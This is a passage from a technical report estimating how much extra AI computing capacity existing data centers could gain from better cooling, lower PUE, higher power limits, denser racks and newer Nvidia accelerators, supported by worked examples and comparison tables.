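A real refrigeration plant needs more power than an ideal one. At 30 percent of the ideal efficiency, which is good for a large plant, removing each watt of heat takes nearly 10 watts. The earlier example site with 10,000 H100s, which drew 12.5 megawatts in all, would need about 68 megawatts just to remove the 7 megawatts of heat from its chips. Buying liquid nitrogen in tankers would only shift the electricity use to the supplier, and absorbing that heat would boil off about 3,000 tonnes of nitrogen a day.

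Even a chip designed for cryogenic cooling would struggle to save electricity overall. With an ideal refrigerator, a chip at 77 kelvin would have to use about a quarter of the power of a room-temperature equivalent to break even, and with a realistic one less than a tenth. Halving the voltage would cut power only to about a quarter, which is not enough with a realistic refrigerator. Cryogenic processors may be useful where speed matters more than electricity use, but they would be new chips in new buildings and would not improve the performance of an existing chip such as the H100.

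### A range for installed chips

A reasonable estimate is that better cooling would speed up chips by 0 to 5 percent if they stay within their present power limits. The low end fits the measured training jobs, and the high end allows for more demanding work and for hot spots like those that reduced the MI300X servers' performance by up to 6 percent. A badly cooled site could gain more, with the 17 percent from the stress test as a rough ceiling, but few owners of such expensive chips would tolerate losses that large for long.

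If owners could also raise the power limit by 20 to 40 percent, a gain of 5 to 15 percent is more plausible. Evidence from Blackwell, AMD and the H100 suggests that raw speed would rise by about 10 to 20 percent, but memory and communication limits would reduce that gain by about a third. Extra failures could reduce it further. A gain above 20 percent would require nearly all of today's chips to have a safety margin about as generous as the K20's.

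Some chips can be sped up more quickly, because their owners run them below their rated power. The university computing center where Afzal and colleagues ran their tests caps its H100s at 500 watts by default. Raising the cap to 700 watts would take minutes and make heavy arithmetic about 20 percent faster, provided the building could supply the electricity and remove the heat. It isn't public how many AI companies run their chips this way.

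All of the larger gains depend on spare electricity. A site with none would have to switch off 29 percent of its chips to give the rest 40 percent more power each. If the H100's performance keeps rising with power above 700 watts as it does between 500 and 700, the site's total output would fall by about 14 percent. Operators short of power therefore have good reason to run more chips at lower power instead. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises software that lets a site run up to 40 percent more GPUs on the same power budget.

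Computing capacity has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 5 percent gain on every chip in the world would equal less than three weeks of growth, and a 15 percent gain would equal a little under two months.

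## How much computing can better cooling free up across a whole site?

Running chips harder takes extra electricity, which many sites don't have. Better cooling can free some up, because a site that uses less power to remove heat has more left for computers. The AI sites of the largest cloud companies could run roughly a tenth more computers this way, and less efficient sites could run a quarter more or better. Nvidia's widely repeated figure of 40 percent comes mostly from managing the chips' own power, and it applies better to serving users than to training. In every case, the owner has to install more chips to get the benefit.

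### How heat leaves a building

In a traditional data center, fans in each server blow air over metal fins attached to the chips. Air handlers draw in the hot air, cool it by passing it over coils carrying cold water, and blow it back into the hall. The warmed water flows to a chiller, a large refrigerator whose compressor raises the heat to a temperature above the outdoor air's so that it will flow outside. Some chillers release this heat directly into the outdoor air, while others pass it to a cooling tower, which removes it by evaporating water.

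The compressor uses a lot of electricity. In a worked example, NREL (2024), a US government energy laboratory, starts with a compressor system that uses one watt of electricity for every three watts of heat it moves. That alone would give a site a PUE of about 1.33. A system that used outside air and evaporating water whenever the weather allowed needed 95 percent less electricity over the year, and its compressor ran for only 51 hours. Letting the computers run in warmer air raised the saving to 98 percent.

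Liquid can replace air inside the server. A cold plate is a metal block that sits on a chip, with liquid flowing through it. According to Supermicro's product page *GPU SuperServer SYS-422GS-NBRT-LCC*, cold plates capture up to 87 percent of the heat from a server with eight Nvidia B200s. The rest goes into the air, so the hall still needs air handlers. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. It captures nearly all the heat and needs no fans, but it requires special tanks and compatible hardware.

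Cold plates and immersion only get the heat out of the server. The building still has to release it through a chiller, a cooling tower or a dry cooler, which is a large outdoor radiator with fans. A dry cooler consumes no water and little electricity, but it can't cool a liquid below the outdoor air temperature. Berkeley Lab (2025) describes a supercomputing center in California that uses cooling towers and outside air, with no refrigeration. Some of the newest AI sites still depend on chillers, though. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies rows of 24-fan chillers in satellite pictures of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

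### The most that cooling can free

The computers in a building get its total power divided by its PUE. If the total stays fixed, an improvement in PUE therefore gives:

> **Growth in computer power** = old PUE ÷ new PUE

A 100-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.5 delivers 66.7 megawatts to its computers. At 1.1 it would deliver 90.9 megawatts, or 36 percent more. A site that starts at 1.2 delivers 83.3 megawatts, so reaching 1.1 would add only 9 percent. A perfect PUE of 1.0 would add only 20 percent, and better cooling can't achieve all of that gain, because the overhead also includes lighting and losses in transformers and backup batteries.

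Because PUE counts server fans as part of the computers, removing them can make a site's PUE look worse. Suppose 80 of a site's 100 megawatts reach the computers, and a tenth of that runs fans. Without the fans, the computers need 72 megawatts. If the other 20 megawatts of overhead stay the same, PUE rises from 1.25 to 1.28, although the site can now power 11 percent more computers. A tenth is reasonable for air-cooled AI servers. In the H100 comparison by Latif and colleagues, the liquid-cooled server drew about a kilowatt less than the air-cooled one, and such servers draw at most about ten kilowatts. Most of the newest AI servers already use liquid cooling, so they already have much of this gain.

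Operators usually publish PUE as an average over the year, but a site needs enough power for its hottest afternoon, when the chillers work hardest. The owner of NREL's example system would have to reserve power for a compressor that runs 51 hours a year, or slow the computers down during those hours. Epoch AI therefore estimates a "peak PUE", which is the site's total power capacity divided by its computers' power capacity. Epoch AI uses a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and 1.4 for everyone else.

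The survey averages in the table come from *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), which gives bigger sites more weight. The company figures come from Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* and, for Amazon's cloud business, Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026).

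| Sites | PUE | Extra computer power at a PUE of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average data center | 1.52 (annual) | 38% |
| Average, weighted by capacity | 1.36 (annual) | 24% |
| AI sites of other operators | 1.4 (peak) | 27% |
| AI sites of hyperscalers | 1.2 (peak) | 9% |
| Amazon's cloud | 1.15 (annual) | 5% |
| Google | 1.09 (annual) | none |

AI training mostly belongs near the efficient end. Epoch AI cites an estimate that specialized AI sites in the US averaged 1.14 in 2023, when the average for all US data centers was 1.43. One reason, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white-paper summary on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, is that a company that controls both its servers and its buildings can design them together. A landlord has to cool whatever the tenants bring. (Amazon paid for the research and came out well in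 it.)

Epoch AI covers 96 large AI sites, whose computers have a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. It estimates that the sites' total power is 20 to 50 percent higher than that. Bringing every site to a peak PUE of 1.1 would free between 1.4 and 5.5 gigawatts for more computers.

Better cooling has already given the industry one large gain, over seven years. Donnellan and colleagues put the average PUE at 2.5 in 2007 and 1.65 in 2014, which means 52 percent more power for computers from the same electricity. Operators achieved this with cheap measures such as warmer supply air, barriers between hot and cold aisles, and better controls. The gain in the twelve years since has been about 9 percent, mostly because new buildings are more efficient than old ones. Larger upgrades to an old site are often expensive, and some are impossible without interrupting service.

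### Warm-water cooling

Nvidia's Rubin generation uses hot liquid coolant to avoid running a compressor. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, explains that liquid cools every component in a Rubin system, so the servers have no fans. The coolant, three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, can enter at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. On a 35 °C day, a dry cooler can bring it back to 45 °C without refrigeration. If the chips needed coolant at 20 °C, the site would have to run a chiller.

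A single chip would run best with colder coolant. If Rubin loses efficiency with heat at the same rate as the old K20 GPU, coolant that is 25 degrees warmer would raise the chips' power use by 3 or 4 percent. A compressor like the one in NREL's baseline would use about 33 percent as much power as the chips, so a site would save far more power by avoiding the compressor than it would lose by letting its chips run warm.

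How often a site needs chillers depends on where it is. In Parker's post, Nvidia's director of data center cooling says sites in some climates might need them for "maybe 1% of the year". Nvidia's planning guide is more cautious. It says a site in Ireland may need help from other cooling equipment only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need that help for much of the year, and chillers in the hottest conditions.

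A site that needs chillers for even 1 percent of the year must reserve power for them. But its owner could install extra computers, run them on that power for the other 99 percent, and switch them off in a heat wave. A training run that lost a tenth of its chips for 1 percent of the year would lose only about 0.1 percent of its compute, so this looks worthwhile wherever the wiring allows it.

Existing halls can't simply raise their cooling water to 45 °C. Parker notes that earlier liquid-cooled servers were hybrids, with cold plates on the processors and moving air for everything else. Fitting an air-cooled hall with liquid cooling requires construction, but smaller temperature increases are easy. Parker cites an industry estimate that each degree of warming at the chiller plant cuts cooling costs by about 4 percent. If cooling takes a tenth of a site's power, five degrees would free a little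 under 2 percent of the total, with no new equipment.

### Where the 40 percent comes from

*Why Cooling Optimization Now Matters More Than Chip Efficiency*, a newsletter post by nicosmid, makes the claim in its usual form, that Nvidia's next platform gets 40 percent more GPUs from the same power "by optimizing cooling, not silicon".

The figure goes back to Nvidia's May 31 announcement of DSX MaxLPS, a package of site designs and power-management software, but Nvidia worded it differently. The company said that 45 °C cooling, combined with technologies inside the rack, would let operators run "up to 40% more GPUs at their most energy-efficient operating point" (Nvidia, 2026). So the extra GPUs fit partly because each one runs below its maximum power.

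In a longer technical account, Nvidia says the largest part of the package is software that steers power around the data center. In tests on inference, its engineers cut the power reserved for each rack of 72 GPUs from 125 to 90 kilowatts for the current GB200 and from 136 to 101 kilowatts for Rubin, and they report that the racks maintained their throughput. The same power could then supply 39 percent more GB200 racks or 35 percent more Rubin racks.

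Those percentages are the old rack power divided by the new, so they don't include any gain from a more efficient cooling plant. The 40 percent for Rubin is a projection. If the 35 percent from the test carries over, everything else, including the warm water, has to add only about 4 percent to reach it, roughly the gain from improving PUE from 1.14 to 1.10. Nvidia hasn't published a breakdown, and cooling's share could be somewhat larger because, according to Nvidia's planning guide, the full 40 percent requires a building designed for 45 °C cooling.

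The result also depends on how much power the operator had reserved for each rack. Nvidia's guide gives a Rubin rack a maximum rating of 227 kilowatts, far above the 136 kilowatts in the test. An operator who had reserved the full 227 kilowatts per rack could fit more than twice as many racks at 101 kilowatts, but each would run demanding work more slowly than it could with more power. Nvidia also ran these tests on its own product, and that product helps it sell more GPUs to customers who have run out of power. It offers customers a pilot to check whether four racks outperform three on the same power, but the software is not yet meant for general production use.

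### Power that sites reserve but don't use

The software can find spare power because data centers reserve far more than they normally use. An operator typically sets aside the most power each rack could draw, because an overloaded circuit would trip its breaker and shut the racks down. Many sites also have duplicate power feeds, each able to carry the whole load if the other fails, so each normally runs at half capacity or less. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers use only around 50 percent of their grid connection capacity on average, but cautions that the evidence is thin.

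Data center operators have long used oversubscription, which means installing more equipment than the power supply could support if everything peaked at once. Fan, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, found that groups of several thousand Google servers peaked at 7 to 16 percent below their theoretical maximum, and whole data centers at almost 40 percent below. The larger the group, the less likely it was that all the machines would be busy together. For safety, operators also use capping, in which software lowers the power limits of some machines if the total gets too close to the overall limit.

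Training clusters have much less spare power for extra servers than inference clusters do. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) reports that inference in production clusters peaked at 79 percent of the power reserved for it, while training peaked at 97 percent. In simulations, the paper's power-capping system allowed 30 percent more inference servers on the same power with little loss of performance. A training cluster that peaks at 97 percent has room for about 3 percent more servers.

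The difference arises partly because training keeps chips busier. In their model of US electricity use, Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80 percent of their computing capability in training and 20 percent in inference. Timing also matters, because in training all the GPUs do heavy arithmetic together, then all wait together while they exchange results. Suppose each of 100 racks spends half its time at 140 kilowatts and half at 80. If the racks all peak together, the site needs 14 megawatts. If they serve unrelated users, their total stays near 11 megawatts and almost never exceeds 12, so 14 megawatts would support about 17 more racks.

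Capping also does more harm in training, since one slowed GPU can hold up all the others. A better remedy is to even out the peaks by storing a little energy in the rack and releasing it during the bursts. Nvidia builds this smoothing into the GB200 rack and says it lets operators fit more GPUs into the same power budget. Smoothing can't do much for a run that draws close to its maximum power nearly all the time.

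Duplicate feeds and backup generators are a more promising source of power for training. A chatbot with millions of users can't go offline whenever a feed fails, but a training run can restart from its last saved state. A developer in a hurry might connect more chips to the second feed and accept an occasional stoppage. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak demand, so some sites may have accepted this risk from the start.

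### Freed power needs more chips

A lower PUE leaves more power for chips, but it doesn't by itself make the installed ones compute more. If the 100-megawatt site described earlier gives 70 percent of its computer power to H100s at 700 watts each, it can run about 83,000 of them at a PUE of 1.2 and about 91,000 at 1.1. Until the owner installs the extra 7,600, the improvement only reduces the electricity bill, unless the existing chips have been held below their rated power and the owner raises their limits. Moving from 1.5 to 1.1 would free enough power for about 24,000 more H100s. The new chips also need racks, network connections and floor space. In its guide, Nvidia tells owners of existing sites to check their space, networking and cooling before they count on any spare power.

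At a hyperscaler's training site, better cooling would make room for 9 percent more chips and unused margins for another 3 percent, or about 12 percent in total. An inference site with the same PUE might fit 42 percent more, if the 30 percent from Patel and colleagues' simulations replaces the 3 percent. If the owner had the chips ready, the training site's gain would equal six weeks of growth at the recent global rate of 2.5-fold a year, and the inference site's gain about four and a half months.

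The world's total would grow by that much only if enough chips were sitting idle for lack of power. Otherwise, extra chips at one site would mean fewer at another. By Epoch AI's estimates, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. Making 12 percent more room at every working site would have absorbed 1.4 to 1.9 million of them. Nobody has published how many lacked electricity and how many were still in transit or not yet installed.

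## Does packing chips more densely add training capacity?

Denser packing lets a building hold more chips, but it doesn't provide the extra chips or the electricity to run them. It can quickly add training capacity only at a site that has run out of rack space but still has spare power. Few existing data centers are like this, because one rack of current AI chips uses as much power as dozens of ordinary racks.

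### From 20 kilowatts a rack to 660

An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts. Nvidia tells customers that two of these servers are the practical maximum for a rack in an air-cooled data center, although three or four may fit if the site was designed for high density from the start. The example racks in Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a planning guide for H100 clusters, draw more than 40 kilowatts each.

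Air can't cool racks much beyond that. If air warms by 15 degrees as it passes through a rack, each cubic metre removes about 18 kilojoules, so a 120-kilowatt rack needs between six and seven cubic metres of air every second. Water warming by 10 degrees would remove the same heat at about three litres a second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a 120-kilowatt rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, and Nvidia says that cooling it with air alone would require air that is either below freezing or moving at close to gale speed.

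The table's figures for the GB300 and the two Rubin racks come from a TrendForce market research note, *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026). The B300 figure comes from Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for that chip. Power per GPU includes each GPU's share of the power used by the rack's other equipment.

| Rack | GPUs | Rack power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
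| H100, ordinary air-cooled site | 16 | about 20 kW | 1.3 kW |
| H100, high-density site | 32 | over 40 kW | 1.3 kW |
| B300 in a standard rack | 32 | 56 kW | 1.8 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120 kW | 1.7 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 150 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 225 kW | 3.1 kW |
| Rubin Ultra (planned) | 144 | 660 kW | 4.6 kW |

Rack power has nearly doubled since the GB200 because each GPU draws more power. The number of GPUs in a rack hasn't changed, so this part of the trend has little to do with packing.

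The figures also depend on whether they are for typical or maximum power. RDP's *GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's guide, puts the GB300 rack's sustained draw at about 120 kilowatts, a fifth below TrendForce's figure. TrendForce's figure for the Rubin rack is likewise close to that rack's maximum rating.

The planned Rubin Ultra rack, Kyber, would pack chips more densely by standing the circuit boards on end to fit 144 GPUs. Nvidia first called it the NVL576 because, as Heise's *Kyber Rack* explains, each GPU contains four pieces of silicon. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that the rack would arrive a year late because the large circuit board that joins its parts is hard to manufacture. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that a stopgap design was also dropped because customers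 objected to it. That left Nvidia with no proven way to link more Rubin Ultra chips than its current rack holds. Tighter packing can therefore delay new compute if the chips are ready before the rack.

Kyber's power draw is also uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of 600 kilowatts in 2025, but Lockwood notes that Nvidia did not repeat it when it showed a redesigned rack in 2026. Nvidia is preparing for racks that draw more power, and *Liquid Cooling is Coming to the Power Shelf* (Miller, 2026) describes its work with a supplier on power equipment for racks of 750 kilowatts to a megawatt.

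### The average data center

Most of the world's racks are far below these levels. AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, found in its 2026 survey that average rack density had risen from 16 to 27 kilowatts in a year. The average was 6.1 kilowatts in the first edition of the survey (Kleyman 2026, *The Data Center Density Dilemma*, on AFCOM's site).

Uptime Institute's figures are much lower. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators for the most common rack density in their data center, and the average answer was 11 kilowatts, up from 9 in 2025. Asking for the most common density probably explains part of the gap, because a few very dense AI racks can raise a site's average without changing its most common density. The two organizations also surveyed different people.

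The increase in the Uptime survey's average rack density seems to come more from new AI buildings joining the sample than from old halls becoming much denser. Without the few new facilities that typically run racks above 30 kilowatts, the average rose only from 7.5 to 7.8 kilowatts. The most commonly reported density is still 4 to 5 kilowatts per rack. According to Uptime Institute, the typical rack draws less than 10 kilowatts in 69 percent of data centers, and only 24 percent have any rack of 30 kilowatts or more.

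A hall with 200 racks at 5 kilowatts each has one megawatt for its computers. That would run eight GB200 racks or four Vera Rubin racks, leaving more than 190 rack positions empty. An owner who wants to fill such a hall with AI chips needs a bigger electricity supply, which denser packing does not provide. Kleyman similarly says that operators are running out of cooling before they run out of space.

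### One hall short of space, another short of power

The number of chips a hall can run depends on whichever resource runs out first:

> **Chips running** = the smallest of (rack positions × chips per rack), (computer power ÷ power per chip) and (chips available)

Packing chips more densely changes only the number of chips per rack. Supermicro (2025) describes a cluster of 32 servers with eight GPUs each, which takes up eight racks with air cooling or four with liquid cooling, not counting a rack for the network. The cluster has 256 GPUs in either case. The liquid-cooled racks hold 64 GPUs each and, with H100s, would each draw about 80 kilowatts.

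Now take a hall with room for 100 racks, where ordinary air cooling allows 16 H100s per rack. It holds 1,600 GPUs, which need about 2 megawatts. The owner installs liquid cooling that allows 64 GPUs per rack. What happens next depends on the power supply:

| Power available for computers | GPUs before | GPUs after | Racks in use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 1,600 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 3 MW | 1,600 | 2,400 | 38 |
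| 8 MW | 1,600 | 6,400 | 100 |

With 2 megawatts, the hall is three-quarters empty and does the same work as before, plus perhaps a tenth more from removing the server fans. With 8 megawatts, the site's capacity quadruples, which equals 18 months of growth at the recent global rate, but the owner also has to find 4,800 more H100s.

A hall with weak cooling can run out of floor space before it uses all its power. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* explains that an operator who can't cool full racks can spread the same servers over more racks, which takes up more floor space. A site could also run short of space before power if its owner secured a large grid connection before putting up all the buildings.

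Owners with plenty of floor space can spread their chips out instead of using dense racks. Nvidia sells its B300 chips in standard racks with ordinary power supplies, and customers can put fewer servers in each rack if local power or cooling requires it, so running recent chips in an old building doesn't require 120-kilowatt racks.

### What closer chips do for training

Dense racks let more GPUs share NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection between GPUs, which is a better reason to build them than saving floor space. NVLink runs mostly over copper, which can carry signals at that speed for only a couple of metres, so the GPUs that share it have to sit close together. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with the other GPUs in its rack, and 0.45 terabytes a second with GPUs elsewhere. NVLink connects eight GPUs in a typical H100 server and 72 in an NVL72 rack.

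Group size matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them on each piece of text. The experts are on different GPUs, so the GPUs must exchange data at every layer that contains experts. In a group of 72, much more of this traffic can stay on the fast links.

For a given set of chips, the gain can't exceed the time that training was losing to communication. If the GPUs spend a share *c* of their time waiting for data from one another, and better links make that part *s* times faster, then:

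> **Training speed-up** = 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c* ÷ *s*)

With links seven times faster, a training run that spent 20 percent of its time waiting for data would speed up by 21 percent, and one that spent 40 percent would speed up by 52 percent. These shares are only illustrations, and good software can make them much smaller. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, on servers with only eight linked GPUs each. Its engineers scheduled the work so that nearly all the traffic between servers happened while the GPUs were calculating. Linking more GPUs together would have saved the engineers effort, but probably not much training time.

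Independent measurements of training are scarce. Go and colleagues, who found the hot spots in clusters of up to 64 GPUs, also compared smaller clusters that had more memory per GPU with larger clusters that had less. The smaller clusters could train faster when communication was the bottleneck, but only after careful tuning. In other cases the larger clusters were faster. That fits the formula, since better links don't help when communication isn't the bottleneck.

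Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin racks could train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters in a month using a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 racks would need. Both racks link 72 GPUs, so the fourfold gain has to come from faster chips, memory and links rather than from a larger group of GPUs. The projection therefore doesn't show whether packing chips more densely adds training capacity.

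The largest gains are claimed for inference. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens (word fragments) per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for the GB200, again with 72 GPUs in each system. RDP puts the GB300 rack's output at roughly 50 times that of a system from the H100's generation. That comparison reflects larger groups of GPUs, but also faster chips and less precise arithmetic, and it shouldn't be applied to training.

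Inference has more to gain from large groups than training does. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the GPUs have to read the model's parameters from memory. Spreading the model over 72 GPUs lets them read from 72 sets of memory chips at once. Each token also requires so little arithmetic that the GPUs have little time to communicate while they compute. Training processes thousands of tokens together, which gives the GPUs much more to compute between exchanges.

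If larger groups make training 20 percent faster, the gain equals about two and a half months of growth at the recent global rate. To get it, an owner has to buy new racks with new chips. Moving installed H100 servers closer together doesn't help, because each server's NVLink network connects only its own eight GPUs, and servers in the same cabinet still exchange data over the slower network.

Large groups of GPUs may also stop needing dense packing. The Next Web describes a planned Nvidia system that links eight racks with optical cables, and The Decoder mentions plans for a group of 1,152 GPUs in eight Kyber racks. Optical links work over much longer distances than copper, so a future group wouldn't have to fit in one rack.

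### What a conversion takes

Most of the work in converting an air-cooled hall to liquid cooling is plumbing and wiring. Cold plates need a coolant distribution unit, which pumps clean coolant past the chips and transfers their heat to another loop or to the air. A Vera Rubin rack drawing 225 kilowatts needs more than five litres of coolant a second if the coolant warms by 10 degrees. Ten racks need as much flow as a fair-sized swimming pool's pumps can deliver, and a leak can damage very expensive electronics.

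*Designing the modern AI cooling stack* (Dladla, 2026) reviews the options from the perspective of Schneider Electric, which sells this equipment. The quickest option is a unit that takes heat from the liquid and blows it into the hall, where the existing air conditioning removes it. This requires no new pipes between the building's water system and the rack, and it suits anything from one server to a few racks. But the air conditioning still has to remove the same amount of heat, so the unit allows individual racks to be denser without raising the hall's total cooling capacity.

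Larger projects connect the coolant units to the building's chilled water, or build a separate outdoor cooling system with its own pipes, which takes longer. Units that serve more than ten racks each cost less per unit of heat removed, but when one fails, it affects all of its racks and could stop an entire training run.

The hall also still needs some of its air cooling. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #0019* is a 1.2-megawatt layout with eight GB200 racks at 132 kilowatts each and ten racks of supporting equipment at 12 kilowatts each. Liquid removes 76 percent of the heat, and air removes the other 24 percent. The air-cooled share is nearly 290 kilowatts, about the heat that 58 ordinary 5-kilowatt racks produce.

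Floor strength may also limit how densely chips can be packed. RDP lists a GB300 rack at 1.36 tonnes, or about 1.9 tonnes per square metre on a footprint of 0.6 by 1.2 metres. The owner of an older building might have to strengthen a raised floor or stand the racks directly on concrete.

The electrical problem is that a rack drawing more power at the same voltage needs more current (current = power ÷ voltage). Nvidia's present racks distribute electricity at 54 volts through thick copper bars called busbars. At that voltage, a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 2,200 amps, a 225-kilowatt rack about 4,200 and a 660-kilowatt rack more than 12,000. The heat lost in a given busbar rises with the square of the current. Nvidia says the 54-volt design starts to reach physical limits above 200 kilowatts, and that in a one-megawatt Kyber rack its power equipment would leave no room for computers.

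At 800 volts, the 660-kilowatt rack would need only 825 amps. Nvidia is moving to that voltage and putting the power equipment in a separate cabinet. TrendForce expects this cabinet to be optional for Vera Rubin and widespread in 2028, with each one supporting one or two Rubin Ultra racks. Including the power cabinets lowers the average from 660 kilowatts per rack to between 330 and 440 kilowatts per cabinet, so denser racks save less floor space than the per-rack figure implies. Miller points out that the liquid-cooled version of the power equipment will also need water at every power cabinet, which halls with air-cooled power equipment don't have.

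Even new buildings have had trouble with racks this dense. SemiAnalysis reported overheating, faulty power delivery and leaking hose connectors in early GB200 racks, although it judged most of the problems minor.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The best-known redesign is Meta's. In late 2022 the company stopped work on several data centers to redesign them for AI (Miller, 2022, *Meta Rethinks its Data Center Design for an AI-Powered Future*). It also canceled an expansion in Odense, Denmark. When the trade publication DCD asked why Meta couldn't refit the Odense site for the new design, a spokesman replied that it "does not fit our current needs".

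Meta wrote down data center assets by $1.34 billion as a result, according to its annual report for 2022. But it expected the new design to be 31 percent cheaper than its old one and twice as fast to build, according to Baxtel, a data center directory.

Meta evidently preferred to start again, even with some projects already under construction. This is some evidence against refits as a quick source of compute, but it is limited because Meta was free to build elsewhere, an option that a company under a ban on new sites would not have.

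A much faster case is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI set up in a disused factory in 2024. The company says it took 122 days to get the first 100,000 GPUs running, in liquid-cooled racks of 64, and another 92 days to double that number. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time, so the company brought in gas turbines. The project shows how fast a determined owner can fit dense racks into an empty building. In a working data center, crews also have to move or work around the existing machines, and operators rarely publish how long that takes or what it costs.

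Any conversion that needs a larger electricity supply will probably be slow. TrendForce reports that in mid-2025 the wait was about two and a half years for a large power transformer and four to five years for those with the highest voltages. Connecting a new data center to the grid can take more than five years in parts of the eastern United States. DCD reported that when Huang announced the 600-kilowatt rack in 2025, he told customers to plan land and power two to three years ahead.

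An owner with the equipment at hand could probably add a few liquid-cooled racks to an existing hall in weeks or a few months. Converting a whole hall that already has enough power might take four months to a year, with Colossus near the fast end. If the site needs new transformers or a bigger grid connection, the conversion could easily take as long as building a new data center.

### Why floor area is a poor measure of compute

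The same floor space can hold very different amounts of compute. An ordinary air-cooled rack with 16 H100s uses about 20 kilowatts. A GB200 rack uses 120 kilowatts and has 72 GPUs, each worth 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of 180 H100-equivalents. Replacing the H100 rack with the GB200 rack multiplies the compute in that space by eleven, but multiplies the compute per kilowatt by less than two.

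Floor area can also change while compute stays the same. Air-cooled halls have wide aisles between rows to keep hot and cold air from mixing. Nvidia's engineers say that when everything is liquid-cooled, operators can place racks back to back or put them in shipping containers. An inspector measuring floor area would then find a much smaller data center, even though it held the same chips.

Kilowatts per rack has a similar weakness, since an owner can halve it by spreading the same servers over twice as many racks. Total power is harder to disguise because the site has to supply the chips' electricity and remove their heat however tightly they are packed.

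## How much could new accelerator designs add to existing sites, and how soon?

New chips can add far more to a site than better cooling or denser packing. Replacing a site's H100s with Nvidia's latest chips could let it do about 3.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, on the same electricity. But the owner would have to buy all the new chips, and a new design takes around three years to go from the first plans to a large training run. AI may cut the design work from a year and a half to weeks, but making and installing the chips would still take most of a year.

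### Refilling a 50-megawatt site

If a site's power supply, PUE and MFU stay the same, the site identity reduces to a ratio:

> **Gain from replacement** = new operations per joule ÷ old operations per joule

The energy figure should cover the whole server or rack, not just the chips. Both chips' speeds should also be measured in the same number format, because comparing a new chip's 8-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed usually makes the new one look twice as good as it is.

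This comparison assumes a site that can deliver 50 megawatts to its computers. Nvidia (2024) gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The two Blackwell racks draw 120 and 150 kilowatts. The chip speeds are all for dense arithmetic and come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* and, for Rubin, from Nvidia.

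| System | Power per GPU | GPUs in 50 MW | 8-bit peak (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) | 16-bit peak (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.28 kW | 39,200 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.67 kW | 30,000 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.08 kW | 24,000 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Vera Rubin | 3.15 kW | 15,900 | 27.8 | 6.3 |

In 8-bit arithmetic, the Rubin site is equivalent to about 140,000 H100s, with fewer than half as many chips as the H100 site. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB200 performs better than both of its successors. The GB300 uses its extra power for more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, neither of which helps here. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit circuits but left the 16-bit circuits unchanged because it expects customers to stop using them.

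The Rubin row is the least certain. It assumes the highest power setting, which raises rack power by 20 percent and speed by much less, according to Chu and colleagues. At the more efficient setting, Hashrate Index estimates that a rack draws about 190 kilowatts. Nvidia fits even more chips into the same power, with 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site. At that density, a 50-megawatt site would hold 20,000 GPUs and reach 35 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That total assumes every chip runs at peak speed, but they probably couldn't all do so at once, because Nvidia's count relies on software to limit their power. Supermicro is more conservative and allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs, including supporting equipment, which would give a 50-megawatt site 20 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

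Peak speeds also overstate how much lower precision helps training. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimated that 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 used 3.63 joules per token in 16-bit and 2.46 in 8-bit. Switching to 8-bit doubles the chip's peak speed, but the 8-bit run processed only about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule.

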